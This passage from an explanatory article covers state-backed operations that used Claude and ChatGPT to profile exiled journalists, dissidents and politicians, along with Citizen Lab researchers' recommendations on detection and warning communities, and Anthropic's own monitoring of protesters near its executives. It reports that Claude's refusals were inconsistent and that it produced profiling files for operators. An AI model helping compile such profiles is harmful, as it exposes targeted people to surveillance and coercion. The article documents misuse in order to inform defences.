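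Claude refused some requests whose purpose was plain. In the Uyghur operation, it declined several that involved covert interrogation or large numbers of fake personas. It refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants for a user who wanted to provoke security forces into acting against them. It also turned down explicit profiling requests from the Iranian units. But its refusals were inconsistent, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards did not perform uniformly.

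Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, which stopped further work but could not retrieve files users had already saved. The Malian system runs on its owner's computers with other AI models, so it kept working after the consultant lost access to Claude.

### The Citizen Lab researchers' recommendations

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analysed these cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, published on the website Just Security on 12 October. They work with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital threats to civil society. ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on civil society law, describes digital transnational repression as states or their proxies using technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders. Exiled journalists are frequent targets.

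According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a news digest on the commentary, the researchers see four changes. AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers this work used to require. It can turn the scattered traces of a diaspora community into reports on people's networks, leanings, locations and weaknesses. A few staff can do this work routinely, and the results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants. The researchers add that Anthropic's report does not show that the files led to physical attacks. Their earlier interviews with exiles found a different harm, in which fear and isolation led people to censor themselves and give up advocacy.

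The researchers want AI companies to treat transnational repression as its own threat category and to tell affected communities about it. Google and Apple already warn users targeted by state-backed attackers. This is harder for an AI company, because a journalist profiled with Claude may never have used Claude. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand.

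European law expected Monsanto to tell people about its file on them, but no covert operation will do that, so the AI company may be the only party able and willing to warn them. It is less certain how useful a general warning would be. Uyghur journalists probably already assume that China is watching them, and Anthropic told them more by naming the *Uyghur Post*. Its report doesn't name the 18 members of the European Parliament who were profiled, so any of the Parliament's 720 members could wonder whether there is a file on them. Anthropic writes that it shared indicators with industry partners, but its account of that case doesn't mention warning the people profiled.

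For detection, Pundyk and colleagues recommend looking for a combination of activities: social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of weaknesses and inference of political leanings. Looking for the combination fits the cases well because each activity has innocent uses on its own. It would also flag some people who investigate surveillance. A researcher tracing a network of fake accounts has to monitor posts, estimate locations and guess at political loyalties, so a person should review each match before anyone loses an account.

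The last recommendation is to preserve detailed records of incidents for later lawsuits and criminal investigations. The digest's Chinese edition, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), also covers it. The researchers concede that the law on what companies should keep varies by country and is in dispute. If Anthropic kept everything from the UAE operation, it would also hold its own copy of the files on the journalists, and would need to limit who could read them and for how long.

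None of the four companies the digest looked at, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, had publicly responded to the commentary by 8 November.

### One company's view, and a Chinese official's use of ChatGPT

What is known about these operations depends heavily on Anthropic. It could see what users typed into Claude and what Claude produced, but seldom what happened afterwards. It selected the most notable cases from those it had detected, so they can't show how common such files are. It also has an interest in appearing vigilant. Its report is not quite consistent on the UAE case. In one passage it refers to testimony delivered at a live session of the Human Rights Council, but in another it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. Some findings have outside support. For example, the S2T platform closely resembles the one in the brochure that Forbidden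 Stories described three years earlier.

OpenAI's February 2026 report fills part of the gap, because its investigators could match what a user wrote with events elsewhere. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) recounts that a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of a campaign to silence dissidents abroad. Its participants impersonated US immigration officials and forged court documents. OpenAI linked the official's entries to real incidents, including the publication of a fabricated obituary.

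Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes an official who used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents and foreign politicians. His case is stronger evidence than Anthropic's UAE or Uyghur cases that such operations reach their targets, but weaker evidence that AI makes them more dangerous, because he was mostly writing up what colleagues had done.

Both companies found these users by examining their chatbot activity, and dissidents use the same chatbots. A journalist who hides her notes on a source from a government but pastes them into Claude is trusting Anthropic with them. HRIC notes there is no evidence that the operators in Anthropic's report accessed other users' conversations, but it advises human rights defenders to be careful about what they tell AI tools.

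### Anthropic's monitoring of protests near its executives

Anthropic also monitors some activists for its own purposes. Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* in September 2026 that the company was building an extensive system to monitor people who oppose the rapid development of AI. His evidence comes largely from job postings and a 2025 podcast appearance by two of Anthropic's security managers.

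One of them, Keon Ellison, described an executive's visit to a large city where activists were planning a protest. The organisers moved the protest earlier because of a permit problem. Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning of the change. Anthropic's staff chose another route and brought the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Ellison said that without the warning, executives would have left their meetings and ended up in the middle of the disruption.

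By Ellison's account, this required no file on anybody. The security team needed to know when and where a crowd would gather, which the organisers would have told anyone, and the protest went ahead. Other parts of Boguslaw's report concern individuals. Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", to notice early when somebody is becoming more dangerous. It was already tracking several people involved in incidents that it reported to police. A job posting for an intelligence specialist lists "activism" among the global threats to track and investigate, next to terrorism and crime.

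Anthropic has a real security problem. One user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic called the police, who did not arrest him, and he later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. A security team could hardly ignore such a message. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who has some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face serious liability if it didn't report a threat and somebody then carried it out.

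Anthropic gave the police its account of the threat but withheld the messages, citing its internal policy. That protected whatever else the man had typed, but it left officers unable to judge for themselves how serious he was. Releasing only the threatening messages would have served both the man and the police better.

Boguslaw calls the approach "pre-crime" and treats it as surveillance of dissent, but his evidence supports the "pre-crime" label better than the claim about dissent. He cites no file on a peaceful critic's family or home, and no case in which Anthropic tracked a reporter. But he doesn't report what makes somebody a person of interest or how long the company keeps the record, and Anthropic did not answer his request for comment. The word "activism" in the job posting is reasonable cause for concern, because a specialist whose job is to investigate activism as a threat may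 well end up profiling people who have threatened nobody. Anthropic's own usage policy would forbid a customer to ask Claude for such profiles.
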